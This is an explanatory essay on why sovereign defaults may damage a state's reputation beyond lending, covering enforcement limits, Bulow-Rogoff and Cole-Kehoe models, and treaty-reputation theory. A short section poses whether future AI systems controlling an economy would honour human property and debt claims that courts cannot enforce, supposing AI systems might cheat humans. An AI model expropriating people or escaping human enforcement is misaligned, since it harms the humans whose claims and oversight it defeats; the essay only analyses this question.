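# Reputational spillovers of sovereign default, and whether AI systems would honour human claims for the same reason

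## What does it mean for a default to damage a state's reputation outside lending?

Sovereign debt is money that a national government has borrowed, usually by selling bonds or taking bank loans, and often from lenders abroad. A sovereign default is a government's failure to pay this debt on the agreed terms. Defaults range from mild cases, in which the government agrees with its creditors to pay later or pay less, to repudiation, a flat refusal to pay. Gill, in *Rethinking sovereign default*, warns against treating these as alike, since few investors would see Soviet Russia's repudiation of Tsarist debt in 1918 and Greece's negotiated restructuring of 2012 as the same kind of event.

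Default has at times been the norm. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) report in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* that at the end of 1935, during the Great Depression, Latin American borrowers were in default on the interest for 77 percent, by value, of the dollar loans that Americans held. Private lenders eventually returned, and their long-term commitments to 96 developing countries grew from $32 billion in 1972 to $161 billion in 1978. Gill notes that only a minority of governments default in any given year. That record is odd, because creditors have so little power to make a government pay.

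### Why creditors can rarely collect

When a company stops paying, its creditors go to court, and the court can make it hand over assets, restructure or close down. Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009), in *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, give two reasons why this works badly against a state. Most of a state's assets are inside its own borders, where a foreign court can't seize them, and the law protects much of the rest.

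Until the middle of the twentieth century, that protection began with immunity from suit, which meant that a creditor could not sue a foreign state without its consent. The United States removed this immunity for commercial dealings in 1976, and Britain did much the same in 1978. American courts have since treated the sale of government bonds as a commercial dealing, so a creditor with an unpaid bond can now usually win a judgment. Collecting the money is harder because states keep a separate immunity from seizure, which typically covers central bank reserves and, in the United States, property that serves no commercial purpose.

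Argentina shows how wide the gap can be. By late 2004 creditors had filed almost 140 lawsuits over its default of 2001, and one of them won a judgment for $725 million. Panizza and colleagues list what the creditors then tried to seize, including diplomatic buildings, the American accounts of the Argentine post office and $105 million in central bank reserves in New York. The courts turned down all of these requests. The problem persists: Simson (2026), in *Titan Can Pursue Argentina Assets To Enforce $391M Award*, reports that an American judge let a creditor begin seizing Argentine assets only after nearly two years without payment. (That debt arose from an arbitration award rather than a bond.)

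*Sovereign defaults in court* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018) identifies 158 legal disputes between commercial creditors and 34 defaulting states from 1976 to 2010. Court records show that the creditor's claim was fully satisfied in only ten. That figure probably understates what creditors got, since 85 disputes ended in settlements, mostly on undisclosed terms. Between 2000 and 2010, no government facing a creditor's suit in London or New York sold a bond there, which the study attributes to litigants' ability to intercept the money. After years of this kind of pressure, Argentina paid its remaining creditors more than $10 billion in 2016. Lawsuits have therefore become a real penalty for default, though more by obstructing new borrowing than by giving creditors a state's property. But lawsuits can hardly explain why governments repaid before the 1970s.

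In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, Tomz (2007) drew on archives in nine countries and found surprisingly little evidence across three centuries that creditors forced repayment through military threats, trade sanctions or a joint refusal to lend. Historians still disagree about how many military interventions there were. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) judged that the assets most poor countries held abroad, which creditors might try to seize, were trivial compared with what those countries owed. A government that pays its foreign creditors has therefore usually chosen to do so, with money it could have spent at home.

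### Paying in order to borrow again

Eaton and Gersovitz gave the first influential answer, arguing that governments repay because they expect to need another loan. A country's income rises and falls with harvests and export prices. Its government can protect people from the worst of these swings by borrowing in bad years and repaying in good ones. If it defaults, lenders may stop lending to it, leaving its people to bear the full effect of the next bad harvest.

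An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose a country's income is 80 in one year and 120 in the next, for ever. By borrowing 20 in each lean year and repaying it in the following good year (leaving interest aside), its people can consume 100 every year. In a good year the government could keep the 20 it owes and let them consume 120. After that nobody lends, and consumption swings between 80 and 120 for good. Write *u* for the well-being that a given level of consumption brings, and β for the weight, below one, that the government puts on next year relative to this year. Each two-year cycle after a default offers the same trade, an extra 20 in the good year against a missing 20 in the lean year, so repayment is worthwhile if

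β × [*u*(100) − *u*(80)] ≥ *u*(120) − *u*(100).

The bracket on the left is the larger of the two differences, because an extra 20 raises well-being more for people who have little. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, a common assumption in economics, the condition holds for any β above roughly 0.82. A government with a lower β, which cares less about the future, would default on a loan of 20, and lenders who understood this would offer it less.

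Eaton and Gersovitz derive their idea of a credit ceiling from this. The ceiling is the largest debt at which a government still loses at least as much as it gains by defaulting. When income swings predictably, bigger swings raise the ceiling, because exclusion from borrowing then hurts more. When income is uncertain, the effect is less clear, because a run of bad years can make default tempting just when payment falls due. A government that will never need to borrow again has no reason of this kind to repay, and sensible lenders would refuse it from the start. Charging a defaulter more interest doesn't help either, because a government that does not intend to pay will not mind a higher rate.

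Exclusion from credit may not be a severe enough punishment to explain why governments repay. Lenders and borrower both lose from a permanent ban, so both have a reason to end it early, and Panizza and colleagues report that several governments regained access to foreign credit fairly quickly after the defaults around 2000. A government might also manage without loans by saving in good years. Eaton and Gersovitz argued that creditors could confiscate a defaulter's savings abroad, but later theorists showed that where such savings are safe, a government's reputation among lenders cannot support lending on its own. If so, governments must have another reason to repay, and one candidate is their reputation with people who never lent to them.

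### Partial and general reputation

A party's reputation here means what others believe, based on its past conduct, about how reliably it will keep its commitments. It can differ from one kind of commitment to another. A man who never repays small loans from friends may always pay his rent on time, and a landlord who knows both facts might reasonably ignore the unpaid loans.

Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe based their account of sovereign debt on the distinction between partial and general reputation in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, a 1997 article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Quarterly Review*. Most earlier models gave a government a partial reputation, which counts only in the field where the conduct took place, so a default ruins its reputation with lenders and nobody else. A government with a general reputation has a single reputation for reliability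 that counts in every relationship that needs trust.

In their example, a government defaults on foreign bankers while negotiating a drilling lease with a foreign oil company. The company has lost no money in the default, but it pulls out of the talks. It might do so because an oil company spends heavily on wells before it sells any oil, and once they are drilled, the government could raise its share or take them over. The company therefore has to rely on the government's word for decades. If it treats the default as a sign that the government is unreliable, the government loses the lease because it failed to pay a loan. If the company thinks that governments treat lenders and oil companies quite differently, it keeps negotiating, and the damage remains within lending.

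When the company leaves, Cole and Kehoe say that the loss of reputation has spilled over. Their formal definition is looser than the story, because it requires only that conduct in one relationship changes what the parties to another relationship do, whatever they believe. A stricter sense of reputational spillover is more useful for telling causes apart. It requires that a breach in one relationship makes the parties to another trust whoever committed it less, and act on that distrust.

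Breaking an agreement unrelated to debt can also damage a country's reputation in other areas. Cole and Kehoe imagine that a fishing treaty with Canada has turned out badly for the United States. Breaking it might make Canada warier of American promises on other subjects. It might also worry Japan, which has no stake in the fish but relies on the United States for defence. Japan's reaction would be clearer evidence of lost trust, because Canada would also have a grievance over the broken treaty.

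### Four reasons for one fall in investment

The difference between a grievance and a doubt matters when interpreting what happens after real defaults. Suppose a government defaults and foreign investment in the country drops the following year. The drop alone does not establish that investors have lost faith in the government's promises, because four companies that cancelled their plans could have had four different reasons.

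The oil company leaves because it now expects the government to break the lease. Its departure is a reputational spillover in the strict sense.

A foreign bank that planned to finance a copper mine might also hold some of the government's unpaid bonds. It might then refuse the mine loan to punish the government or press for payment, even though it has no doubts about the mine. Injured creditors can also retaliate in ways that go well beyond lending. Eaton and Gersovitz write that Iran reportedly had trouble carrying out ordinary trade in the autumn of 1979, after banks declared its revolutionary government in default.

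A clothing manufacturer might cancel a planned factory in a defaulting country because the United States has withdrawn the low tariffs the factory would have relied on. The withdrawal is a direct sanction, a penalty deliberately imposed for the breach, whatever anyone thinks of the government's future reliability. Around 1980, American law provided for several such penalties against states that repudiated contracts with American citizens, including the loss of foreign aid and trade preferences, unless the president granted a waiver. Courts can have a similar effect. Schumacher and colleagues describe how creditors with claims of less than $500 million blocked all of the Republic of Congo's oil exports for years, which would deter even an oil company that fully trusted the government.

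The fourth company, a brewer, stays away because the country is in a slump and people are buying less beer. The slump may well have come before the default. In research that Panizza and colleagues survey, defaults tend to follow falls in output, and 62 percent of the defaults in one sample going back to 1820 happened when output was below its trend. A default can also reveal that the government's finances are worse than anyone thought and that taxes will have to rise. An investor who leaves for that reason has learned about the government's ability to pay rather than its good faith.

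All four cancellations look alike in the investment statistics, and they often share the same labels. Gill uses "spillover costs" for any wider harm to the private sector or the domestic economy, including banking crises that involve no judgement about promises. Even a refusal to lend is ambiguous, because the lender may distrust the defaulter, may be punishing it, or both. Cole and Kehoe read Eaton and Gersovitz as saying that default tarnishes a borrower's reputation, whereas Eaton and Gersovitz list exclusion from credit among the "retaliatory actions" that creditors can take.

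The clearest sign of a reputational spillover would be a company refusing to sign a contract with a defaulting government even though it lost nothing in the default, is beyond the reach of any sanction and could expect good business in the country. Such cases are hard to find. But the general-reputation argument depends on distrust caused by the default being a common motive, because the other three reasons (losses, sanctions and poor business prospects) would deter partners outside lending even if they judged the government only by its conduct in their own field.

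### The question about AI systems

Some writers make a similar argument about AI. AI systems might one day run most of an economy in which humans still hold property, debts, shares and promised payments, and human courts might be unable to enforce those claims. These writers expect AI systems to honour the claims anyway. They argue that the systems would depend on promises to each other, and that any system that cheated humans would look unreliable to the rest. In this argument, humans take the place of the foreign bankers and other AI systems take the place of the oil company.

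## Why might a state repay a debt to protect relationships outside lending?

The country whose income swung between 80 and 120 could default and still protect itself against bad harvests, so the fear of facing them without loans doesn't fully explain why it repaid. Instead of repaying in a good year, the government could put the money in a foreign bank and withdraw it when the harvest failed. It would never need another loan, and if the bank paid any interest, its people would end up better off than if it had repaid.

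Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, showed that under fairly broad conditions a reputation for repayment cannot support any lending to a small country, and concluded that direct sanctions must support it. Cole and Kehoe (1996), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, reduce those conditions to two: the government has only its debt relationship to protect, and it can always save abroad at the market rate of return, whatever it has done in the past. They agree that a reputation among lenders is not enough, but deny that sanctions are the only alternative.

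### Defaulting and saving the money

In their article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Cole and Kehoe give a simple version of the argument. Every second year, a government can invest one unit of goods in a project that yields A units a year later. It starts with nothing, so it borrows the unit from foreign bankers. The government and the bankers both give next year's goods a weight of β relative to this year's, and competition among the bankers lowers the repayment per unit lent to 1/β. Borrowing is worthwhile as long as A is larger than 1/β.

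If β is 0.95 and A is 1.5, the government owes 1/0.95, or about 1.053, when the project pays out. If it repays, it has about 0.447 left to consume and can borrow again for the next project, so it gets 0.447 every second year forever.

Suppose the government keeps the whole 1.5 instead. It consumes 0.55 and deposits 0.95 with a bank abroad. A year later the deposit has grown to one unit, which pays for the next project. The government now gets 0.55 every second year without borrowing, so it doesn't matter that the bankers will never lend to it again.

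The extra 0.103 every second year, forever, has a present value of 1.053 at the moment of default. This equals the repayment the government skipped, so the government loses nothing by defaulting. Patience makes no difference here, because 1/β is larger than β whenever β is below one, but in the example without savings, a sufficiently patient government repaid.

Cole and Kehoe call the foreign banks "Swiss bankers" because they accept deposits from any government regardless of its record and always repay them.

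The general proof rules out a better schedule of loans, even one in which the government always has a bigger loan to look forward to. For any pattern of borrowing and repayment, the present value of the debt at each date is the amount owed, discounted back to the start. Bankers can't let the debt grow without limit, because a government that owed enough to finance all its own future projects would certainly default. Discounting shrinks any limited debt towards nothing, so the present value must peak after a finite time.

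From the peak onwards, the government is a net payer. It may still take new loans in some years, but up to any later date its payments since the peak are worth at least as much as the new money it has received. It can therefore default at the peak and open a savings account, paying in whenever it would have paid the bankers and withdrawing whenever it would have borrowed. The account never runs short, so the government can invest and consume exactly as it would have done. The account also holds money it will never need, worth as much as the debt it refused to pay. Since the government can spend that money, it does better by defaulting. Bankers who foresee this will not lend in the first place, and the argument applies to any debt above zero.

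A debt can keep growing long after this peak. Suppose a government owes 100 at 5 percent interest and its lenders let the debt grow by 3 percent a year. At the end of the first year it owes 105 and borrows 103, so it pays a net 2. The new loans get bigger every year, but each is smaller than the payment due at the same time, and the government would be better off with neither. The growing loans therefore give it no good reason to stay on friendly terms with the lenders.

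### How much depends on safe savings?

The result depends heavily on whether the Swiss bankers must honour their contracts with governments. Kehoe and Cole (1994), in *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt*, find that reputation supports no borrowing if they must. If the bankers can default, reputation can support a large amount of borrowing, because a government that can't count on getting its deposits back always has something to gain from a good relationship with its bankers. Eaton and Gersovitz's model, in which creditors might confiscate a defaulter's savings, is closer to this second case.

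A government may not need a foreign bank, though. Cole and Kehoe (1994), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships With Enduring and Transient Benefits*, cite work by the economist Robert Rosenthal showing that investment at home can serve the same purpose. In their own version, an investment project is available every year, and a defaulter puts one unit of its output back into it. Any reliable way of carrying resources into the future at the market rate is enough to undo the lenders' threat.

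In *Enough Potential Repudiation*, a survey of the economic and legal literature, Gelpern and Panizza (2022) report that low- and middle-income countries borrow far more than theories based on sovereign immunity would predict. If Bulow and Rogoff are right about savings, something outside their model must explain those loans.

Some later theorists look for a reason to repay within the debt market itself. In *Reputation and Partial Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2021), lenders do not know whether they face a committed government, which never repudiates its whole debt, or an opportunistic one, which defaults whenever that suits it. One kind can replace the other without lenders noticing. A full default reveals that a government is opportunistic and destroys its reputation, but the reputation recovers with time because a committed government may have taken over since. Larger partial defaults do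 more damage and lead to higher interest rates on the next bonds, a pattern that also appears in the data.

Default carries no direct penalty in this model and has no effect outside lending. Lenders still lend because committed governments repay by assumption, and the interest rate covers the risk that other governments won't. The model plausibly explains who can borrow and at what rate. It is less helpful in explaining why a government that is free to default would keep repaying, because an opportunistic government in the model eventually defaults unless a committed one replaces it first.

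### Adding a relationship that lasts

Bulow and Rogoff noticed a possible exception to their conclusion. As Cole and Kehoe recount, the end of the 1989 article describes a country that has an understanding with its trading partners to keep tariffs low. If the country raises its tariffs or defaults on its debt, a costly trade war follows. Bulow and Rogoff conjectured that the prospect of such a war might support lending. Cole and Kehoe devote much of their work to finding out when that would be true.

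A second relationship gives a government no extra reason to repay if it is identical to the first. Suppose the government borrows from bankers in two countries, for two identical projects, and a default on either loan ends lending from both. It will then either repay both or default on both. With the same numbers as before, repaying leaves it about 0.895 every second year, and defaulting leaves it 1.10. Both amounts have doubled, so the decision is the same. Losing the second group of bankers does not deter a government that can finance both projects from what it keeps by defaulting. Bernheim and Whinston found a similar result for price-fixing. Firms gain no extra power to collude from meeting in a second market identical to the first, though a different kind of market may help them.

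Cole and Kehoe therefore add another kind of relationship. Every year the government can also run a project that needs workers with special skills. Each worker produces A units and could earn w elsewhere. The government pays the workers after they do the job, so they rely on its word just as the bankers do. With N workers, the government makes a surplus of (A − w)N each year it pays them. Savings cannot replace this relationship, because the government will need the workers again next year however much it has in the bank.

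Now suppose that bankers and workers all refuse to deal with a government that has ever broken a promise to any of them. A government that defaults on its loan will lose its workers too, so it might as well keep their wages. It gains the repayment and one year's pay, 1/β + wN. It gives up the labour surplus from the following year onwards, which is worth β(A − w)N/(1 − β) today. It therefore honours both promises if

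1/β + wN ≤ β(A − w)N / (1 − β).

The right-hand side leaves out the loss of credit because the government can use its own savings instead of borrowing from the bankers, so the deterrent comes entirely from the workers.

If the inequality fails for a full loan, a smaller loan may still be possible. The government will repay any amount up to the labour surplus it would lose, minus the wages it could withhold. The table uses β = 0.95 and A = 1.5.

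| Size of workforce (N) | Wage (w) | Gain from defaulting on a full loan and on wages | Labour surplus lost | Largest loan the government would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.05 | 9.5 | 1 (all it needs) |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.45 | 1.9 | 0.475 |

With N = 1 and w = 1, the government would lose more than four times what it gained by defaulting. With a tenth of the workforce, it would lose 0.95 in surplus but could withhold 0.1 in wages, which leaves 0.85 to deter a default on the loan. The government can therefore borrow at most 0.81, which grows to about 0.85 with interest. At this wage, it can borrow the full unit once N reaches about 0.12. The size of the other relationship is a poor guide by itself. In the last row, the workforce is large, but the workers' outside pay is so close to what they produce that the government would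 not lose much if they left.

The largest loan in this model again depends on patience. If β falls to 0.7, with N and w both equal to one, the largest loan is only about 0.12. Cole and Kehoe give the government and the bankers the same β, so in their model an impatient government also faces a high interest rate. The model leaves out the case of a president who expects to lose the next election and so may care much less about the future than the bankers do.

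### What counts as a lasting relationship?

The workers can represent anyone who bears a cost first and then depends on the government to keep its promise. *Models of Sovereign Debt* (Cole and Kehoe, 1997 working paper, published in the *International Economic Review* in 1998) suggests two examples: a foreign company that drills an oil well and a Mexican who opens a tortilla shop. Each trusts the government not to tax the proceeds more heavily than it promised. In this reading, a wage of 1 out of an output of 1.5 means a promised tax of one third, and withholding the wage means a tax of 100%.

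They also model a mutual defence pact. In any year, one of two allies might be at war, and the other can help at some loss to itself. Because each may need help in a future year, the pact remains valuable to both.

By the same calculation, the United States would keep the fishing treaty with Canada, even at a loss, if its other agreements that depend on trust are worth more than it would save by leaving.

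The prospect of losing another relationship can deter default only if that relationship has enduring benefits, meaning that its future value never shrinks towards zero. If the benefits are transient, they eventually become too small to deter a breach, which can make the threat of losing them fail long before then. Cole and Kehoe illustrate this in their 1994 paper with an oil field that two countries share.

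Each country can pump slowly, at one barrel a year, or fast, at two. If together they pump more than two barrels a year, some of the oil is lost. Suppose the field holds 40 barrels and the loss is 10 percent. Each country ends up with 20 barrels if both pump slowly but only 18 if both pump fast, so both would gain from agreeing to pump slowly, provided they are patient enough.

But in the year when only two barrels remain, each country gains by cheating. Under the agreement, each takes one barrel. If one country pumps fast, the two can recover only 1.8 barrels, but that country gets two thirds of them, or 1.2, and has no future oil to lose. Both governments expect the agreement to fail in that final year, so they have nothing to protect in the year before, and by the same logic it collapses from the beginning. A threat to pump fast if the other country defaults on its debts would then be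 useless, because both countries would pump fast anyway.

Cole and Kehoe think that building a single space station, or protecting a fixed stock of intellectual property, would work the same way. However, they note that Glenn Loury found a way for two countries to sustain cooperation over two separate oil stocks, even though both would run out. Small differences can therefore matter, and one can't tell whether a relationship is enduring just from its field.

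This weakens the drilling lease example that Cole and Kehoe use to explain spillover. A country with one oil field and no further use for foreign investors might eventually have little to lose by offending oil companies. The lease deters a default only if the government expects to need other investors after the oil is gone, or expects the oil to last a very long time.

### Why would the workers care about the bankers?

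Cole and Kehoe assume that the workers leave after a debt default, and this assumption is consistent with both sides' incentives. The workers stay away because they expect the government to withhold their wages. The government has no reason to pay any who do come, because nobody will return next year either way. Each side's expectation makes the other's correct. Economists call this an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing course alone.

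Other expectations would be just as consistent. Suppose the workers ignore the government's debts and keep working as long as it pays them. With N = 1 and w = 1, the government would save 1 by withholding wages but lose 9.5, so it keeps paying. It can now default on the bankers without losing any workers, and the bankers foresee this and lend nothing. Cole and Kehoe acknowledge that their model has many equilibria of this sort, in which misconduct affects only the relationship where it took place.

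Bulow and Rogoff's trade war has the same weakness. In the 1997 paper, Cole and Kehoe object that there is no particular reason for a default to start a trade war, and that the country's reputation plays no real part. This is a fair objection, but it also applies to the workers in their own model as described so far, who already know what kind of government they face and so learn nothing about it from a default. Also, if the other countries raise tariffs to punish the default, they are imposing a direct sanction, so Bulow and Rogoff's original conclusion still holds.

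The inequality therefore measures how much a spillover would deter a government if everyone expected one. It gives no reason to expect one.

### A small chance that the government is honest

In Cole and Kehoe's answer, which they develop most fully in the 1997 paper, workers can learn something about the government from a default. They suppose there is a small chance that the government is honest, meaning it would feel so bad about breaking any contract that it never does. Otherwise it is a normal government, which weighs gains and losses as before. Only the government knows which kind it is. They also suppose that all the relationships end at a known date.

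A known end would usually destroy trust. A normal government has no reason to pay in the final year, so nobody who is sure that it is normal will work for it then. It therefore has nothing to lose by not paying the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, as it did with the oil field. This reasoning can fail if the workers think that the government might be honest, because they may then be willing to work, and a normal government has a reason to keep them unsure.

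An honest government would keep every promise, so after a single default on the bankers, the workers know that the government is the normal type and leave. This is a reputational spillover in the strict sense. The model also has essentially only one equilibrium for any fixed length of time, so there is no longer an alternative equilibrium in which workers ignore the debt.

The government's reputation in this model is a number, the probability *p* that its partners give to its being honest. If a normal government would pay this year with probability σ, then after a payment the reputation rises to

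*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)σ].

For instance, if *p* is 0.4 and σ is 0.5, a payment raises the reputation to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If a normal government is certain to pay, the partners learn nothing from a payment, so the reputation does not change.

Workers need to see only a small initial chance that the government is honest. With A = 1.5 and w = 1, a 1 percent chance keeps a normal government paying its workers with certainty until roughly the last dozen years, even if the relationship lasts for centuries. After that, it may or may not pay each year, and if it reaches the final year it defaults. Cutting the initial chance to one in a thousand lengthens this unreliable period by only about six years.

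Lending has to stop slightly earlier, while the remaining labour surplus still outweighs the repayment. With N = 1, that is about three years before the unreliable period begins. With N = 0.1, the surplus can't outweigh a full repayment of 1.053 however long the horizon is, because it can't exceed 0.85, the same limit as in the model with no end date.

The workers are still essential, because if the government deals only with bankers, a small chance that it is honest supports almost no debt. According to the 1994 paper, bankers would start with very small loans and increase them only as they became more confident that the government was honest, for fear of giving a normal government enough money to do without them.

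Cole and Kehoe borrowed this method from 1982 work on chain stores by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts. In that work, an established shop fights off new competitors to preserve a slight suspicion that it would fight at any cost. Cole and Kehoe use the honest type to represent a slight doubt among bankers and investors, who can't be completely sure that a default would have no bad consequences for the government elsewhere. They don't claim that many governments are honest by nature.

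### Does the honest government have to be honest about everything?

The spillover in Cole and Kehoe's model depends on defining an honest government as one that keeps every kind of promise. Workers can infer from a loan default that the government might not pay their wages only because the model excludes governments that would cheat bankers but still pay workers.

In section IV of the 1994 paper, Cole and Kehoe consider governments that may be honest towards workers but not towards bankers. A default now shows workers that the government is not honest towards bankers, but it might still be honest towards workers. If workers think this likely enough to keep working for that reason alone, the spillover disappears. A normal government then defaults on its loans, and bankers who foresee this don't lend.

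In the model, a 1 percent chance that a government is completely honest is enough to keep a normal government paying its workers until about the last dozen years. A 1 percent chance that it is honest towards workers alone would have the same effect, and a default on the debt would not rule this out. If the government defaulted with fifty years to go, the workers would carry on and it would keep paying them for most of that time. It would risk only losing them a few years sooner, several decades in the future. A small chance of honesty towards workers alone can therefore remove the spillover that a small chance of complete honesty can produce.

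In their 1997 paper, Cole and Kehoe claim more confidently that reputation will still support lending as long as one type of government strongly dislikes breaking both kinds of contract, whatever other types exist. They present this as obvious and don't prove it. They may have had the chain-store models in mind, where adding further types of shop changes little. But in the 1994 paper they point out that their own model differs from those in just this respect, and their example of a government that is honest only towards workers looks like a counterexample to the later claim. The earlier, more cautious statement seems better supported. In it they also admit that a suitable choice of doubts can produce nearly any of the original equilibria.

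It also matters which trait the partners are unsure about. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models a central player who bargains with two others at once, where any of the three might be the kind that never gives way. If the central player concedes in one dispute, its opponent in the other sees that it can be moved. This link affects the outcome only when one of the two opponents starts out with the strongest reputation of the three for never giving way. Even then, it never leaves the central player better off than separate negotiations would, and it can leave it worse off. The model is about bargaining in general, but a government renegotiating its debts with two groups of creditors could be in a similar position. A general reputation for honesty helps a government in Cole and Kehoe's model because it allows the government to borrow, but a general reputation for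 stubbornness seems to be much less useful.

Cole and Kehoe's main real-world example is Peru. When Alan García became president in 1985, he immediately limited payments on the country's foreign debt to 10 percent of its exports. Capital flight then accelerated, even though smaller payments reduced the government's need for revenue and so should have made private property safer. Cole and Kehoe conclude that García had damaged his reputation for respecting property and contracts in general. In 1987 he proposed nationalising the banks and insurance companies, which suggests that the investors who left had judged him correctly.

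But when García limited debt payments, he also revoked foreign oil companies' contracts, and he eventually nationalised one of the companies. Even an investor who knew nothing about the debt would have had good reason to leave. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which a government stopped paying its lenders but honoured its oil contracts.

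## What does a default tell partners in other fields?

The workers in Cole and Kehoe's model leave after a default because they think a government that cheats bankers is unlikely to pay wages. Real partners may judge differently. Scholars of international law have debated what partners in one field can infer from a breach in another, because treaties raise much the same question as foreign loans, which is why states mostly keep agreements that courts can rarely enforce.

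### The case for a single reputation

A popular answer is that breaking one agreement makes a state a less attractive partner in all agreements. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, associate this view with the political scientist Robert Keohane, among others. Keohane argued in 1984 that selfish governments may follow international rules even when breaking them would benefit them in the short run, partly to protect their reputations. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes wrote in 1995 that a member of an international organisation that breaks a commitment damages its reputation as a reliable partner, and so risks losing the other benefits of membership. Neither statement strictly requires a state to have a single reputation across all its agreements, and Downs and Jones admit that many writers switch between this view and the view that a state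 has several reputations.

The law professor Andrew Guzman was more explicit in a 2008 book, which Brewster reviews in *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009). He compared a breach to a stone dropped in a lake. The damage is greatest in the field where the state broke its promise, but it spreads in weaker form to others. He argued that it spreads because a breach suggests the state gives little weight to the future (a low β in the lending models). That should worry any partner whose agreement requires the state to give something up now for a later benefit, whatever the agreement is about.

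Guzman (2006) argues in *Reputation and International Law* that whether a breach does this kind of damage depends on what other states expected. To use invented numbers, suppose they expect a trusted state to accept a burden of up to 10 to keep a treaty, and a distrusted one to accept only 4. If the burden is 7 and the trusted state breaks the treaty, they will think less of it. If the burden is 15, they already expected a breach and have no reason to change their opinion. Guzman's example is a state that can't carry out an environmental treaty because a civil war has made parts of the country unsafe for its officials. A default after a collapse in export prices might likewise do little harm to a government's reputation, even among lenders.

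A state's reputation also depends on what it does after a breach. Brewster (2013), in *Pricing Compliance*, points out that some treaties specify a remedy, such as compensation, for breaking their rules. Other members may then treat the remedy as the price of an exception, and think almost as well of a state that breaks a rule and pays as of one that complies. Sovereign debt has no comparable set penalties, but the same reasoning suggests that a government that negotiates a restructuring with its creditors should lose less trust than one that repudiates the debt.

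### When a breach is informative

Downs and Jones found no detailed justification in the literature for the idea that a state has only one reputation, so they tried to supply their own. If reliability came from something like national character, a state would be about equally reliable everywhere, as we expect an honest person to be. But the same state often has very different records under different agreements. If a state were reliable only because a good reputation is useful, it might find one useful in some fields and not in others. Partners who noticed this would judge the state field by field, and it would have several reputations.

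Their own account starts from the fact that the cost of keeping an agreement goes up and down. A state complies while the agreement is worth more to it than compliance costs, and breaks it when the cost rises too far. These costs often move for unrelated reasons. A mild recession might make it harder for a government to repay its loans on time while affecting its human rights commitments quite differently. Other states should therefore lower their opinion of a state that breaks an agreement only in connection with agreements that meet two conditions:

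- the costs of compliance move for the same or similar reasons, and
- the state values the agreement the same as the broken one, or less.

To illustrate the second condition, suppose a state abandons an agreement worth 10 to it when the cost of compliance reaches 12. At the same cost, it would also abandon an agreement worth 5, so its partners in that agreement now have reason to worry. It would still keep an agreement worth 50.

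Downs and Jones illustrate the argument with a teenager you hire to build a website. He says he is an expert, but he struggles with simple problems. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, you might decide that he is untrustworthy and drop your plan to let him look after your house, car and pets while you are away for two months. If you have known him since he was a child and he has always done the work you paid for, you will probably conclude that he knows less about programming than he thinks. You would hesitate to let him teach your daughter to program, but you would still let him look after the house.

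The example fits their theory better than many defaults would, because the teenager tried and failed. Someone who could have repaid a loan but chose not to would worry more of the neighbours.

A closer parallel is the United States around 2000, when it paid its bills to NATO but fell behind on its dues to the United Nations. According to Downs and Jones, officials at each organisation knew about the other's experience but based their plans on the US record with their own. If Downs and Jones are right, a state can have separate reputations even within the single field of paying what it owes.

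States sometimes respond to a breach in one field by withdrawing cooperation in another. Downs and Jones think that most of these responses are attempts at coercion, like the sanctions on Iraq after it broke its agreement with the United Nations on weapons inspections. They suggest that a state that has lost trust will cut back where the next breach would hurt it most, while a state that wants to apply pressure will cut back where the violator will suffer most. By this test, the oil company that refuses to drill after a default is protecting itself, while the bank that withholds finance from a copper mine to get its bonds paid is applying pressure.

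They also observe that the literature contains almost no examples of a breach in one field that damaged a state's reputation in every other field. But states that feared such damage would avoid the breaches most likely to cause it, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Other researchers have since looked for such damage in treaty data.

### What the two conditions imply for debt

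The first condition allows for some spillover from a default. A recession that leaves a government short of money gives it more reason to stop paying its lenders, and also to raise tariffs or demand a larger share of an oil company's profits. Downs and Jones expect breaches of trade agreements to be unusually informative because recessions affect so many other commitments. An oil company that saw a government default in a recession could reasonably worry about its own lease, at least until the recession ended.

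The second condition is a more serious problem for Cole and Kehoe's argument, which requires the relationships at risk to be worth more to the government than the debt it would escape. Partners who know they are worth that much have little reason to leave after a default, since the government would be foolish to cheat them. A default should therefore do the least damage to the relationships that could best deter it.

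There are two ways around this difficulty. A government may have many smaller relationships that are each worth less to it than its standing with lenders but together are worth more than the debt. Partners may also not know how much the government values its relationship with them. Downs and Jones concede that their theory requires states to have a lot of information, since each has to estimate how much another state values dozens of agreements and why that state's costs vary. A company that can't make these estimates may use the default as a rough guide.

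### New states and powerful states

New states are the exception to the rule of separate reputations. They have no record in other fields to set against a breach, so partners may draw a broad conclusion from it. Other states also tend to test a newcomer with modest agreements before they risk anything important, which gives a new state that hopes for better agreements a strong reason to keep the minor ones. The same applies to a regime that breaks sharply with its country's past. When Soviet Russia repudiated the Tsarist debt in 1918, its government had almost no record of any kind, so on this theory the repudiation should have alarmed partners well beyond the bond market.

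This period of extra care is short in fields where states often have the chance to comply, such as trade, and longer for military alliances, which allies seldom have to honour.

The theory implies that reputation protects weak states less than powerful ones, although weak states need the protection more. If a government cheats a small partner, larger ones can assume that it values them more and would treat them better, whereas cheating its most important partner gives all the others reason to worry. Breaking a promise to a powerful state therefore damages a government's reputation more. Downs and Jones limit this claim to agreements, such as trade deals and alliances, that allow a state to cheat one partner and not another. A state that breaks a climate treaty harms all the members, so the damage to its reputation depends on how highly it values the treaty as a whole.

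The effect of a default on other partners also depends on which creditors go unpaid. A government that stops paying scattered foreign bondholders might not frighten an oil company it depends on for most of its revenue, but a default on its main trading partner could frighten many others.

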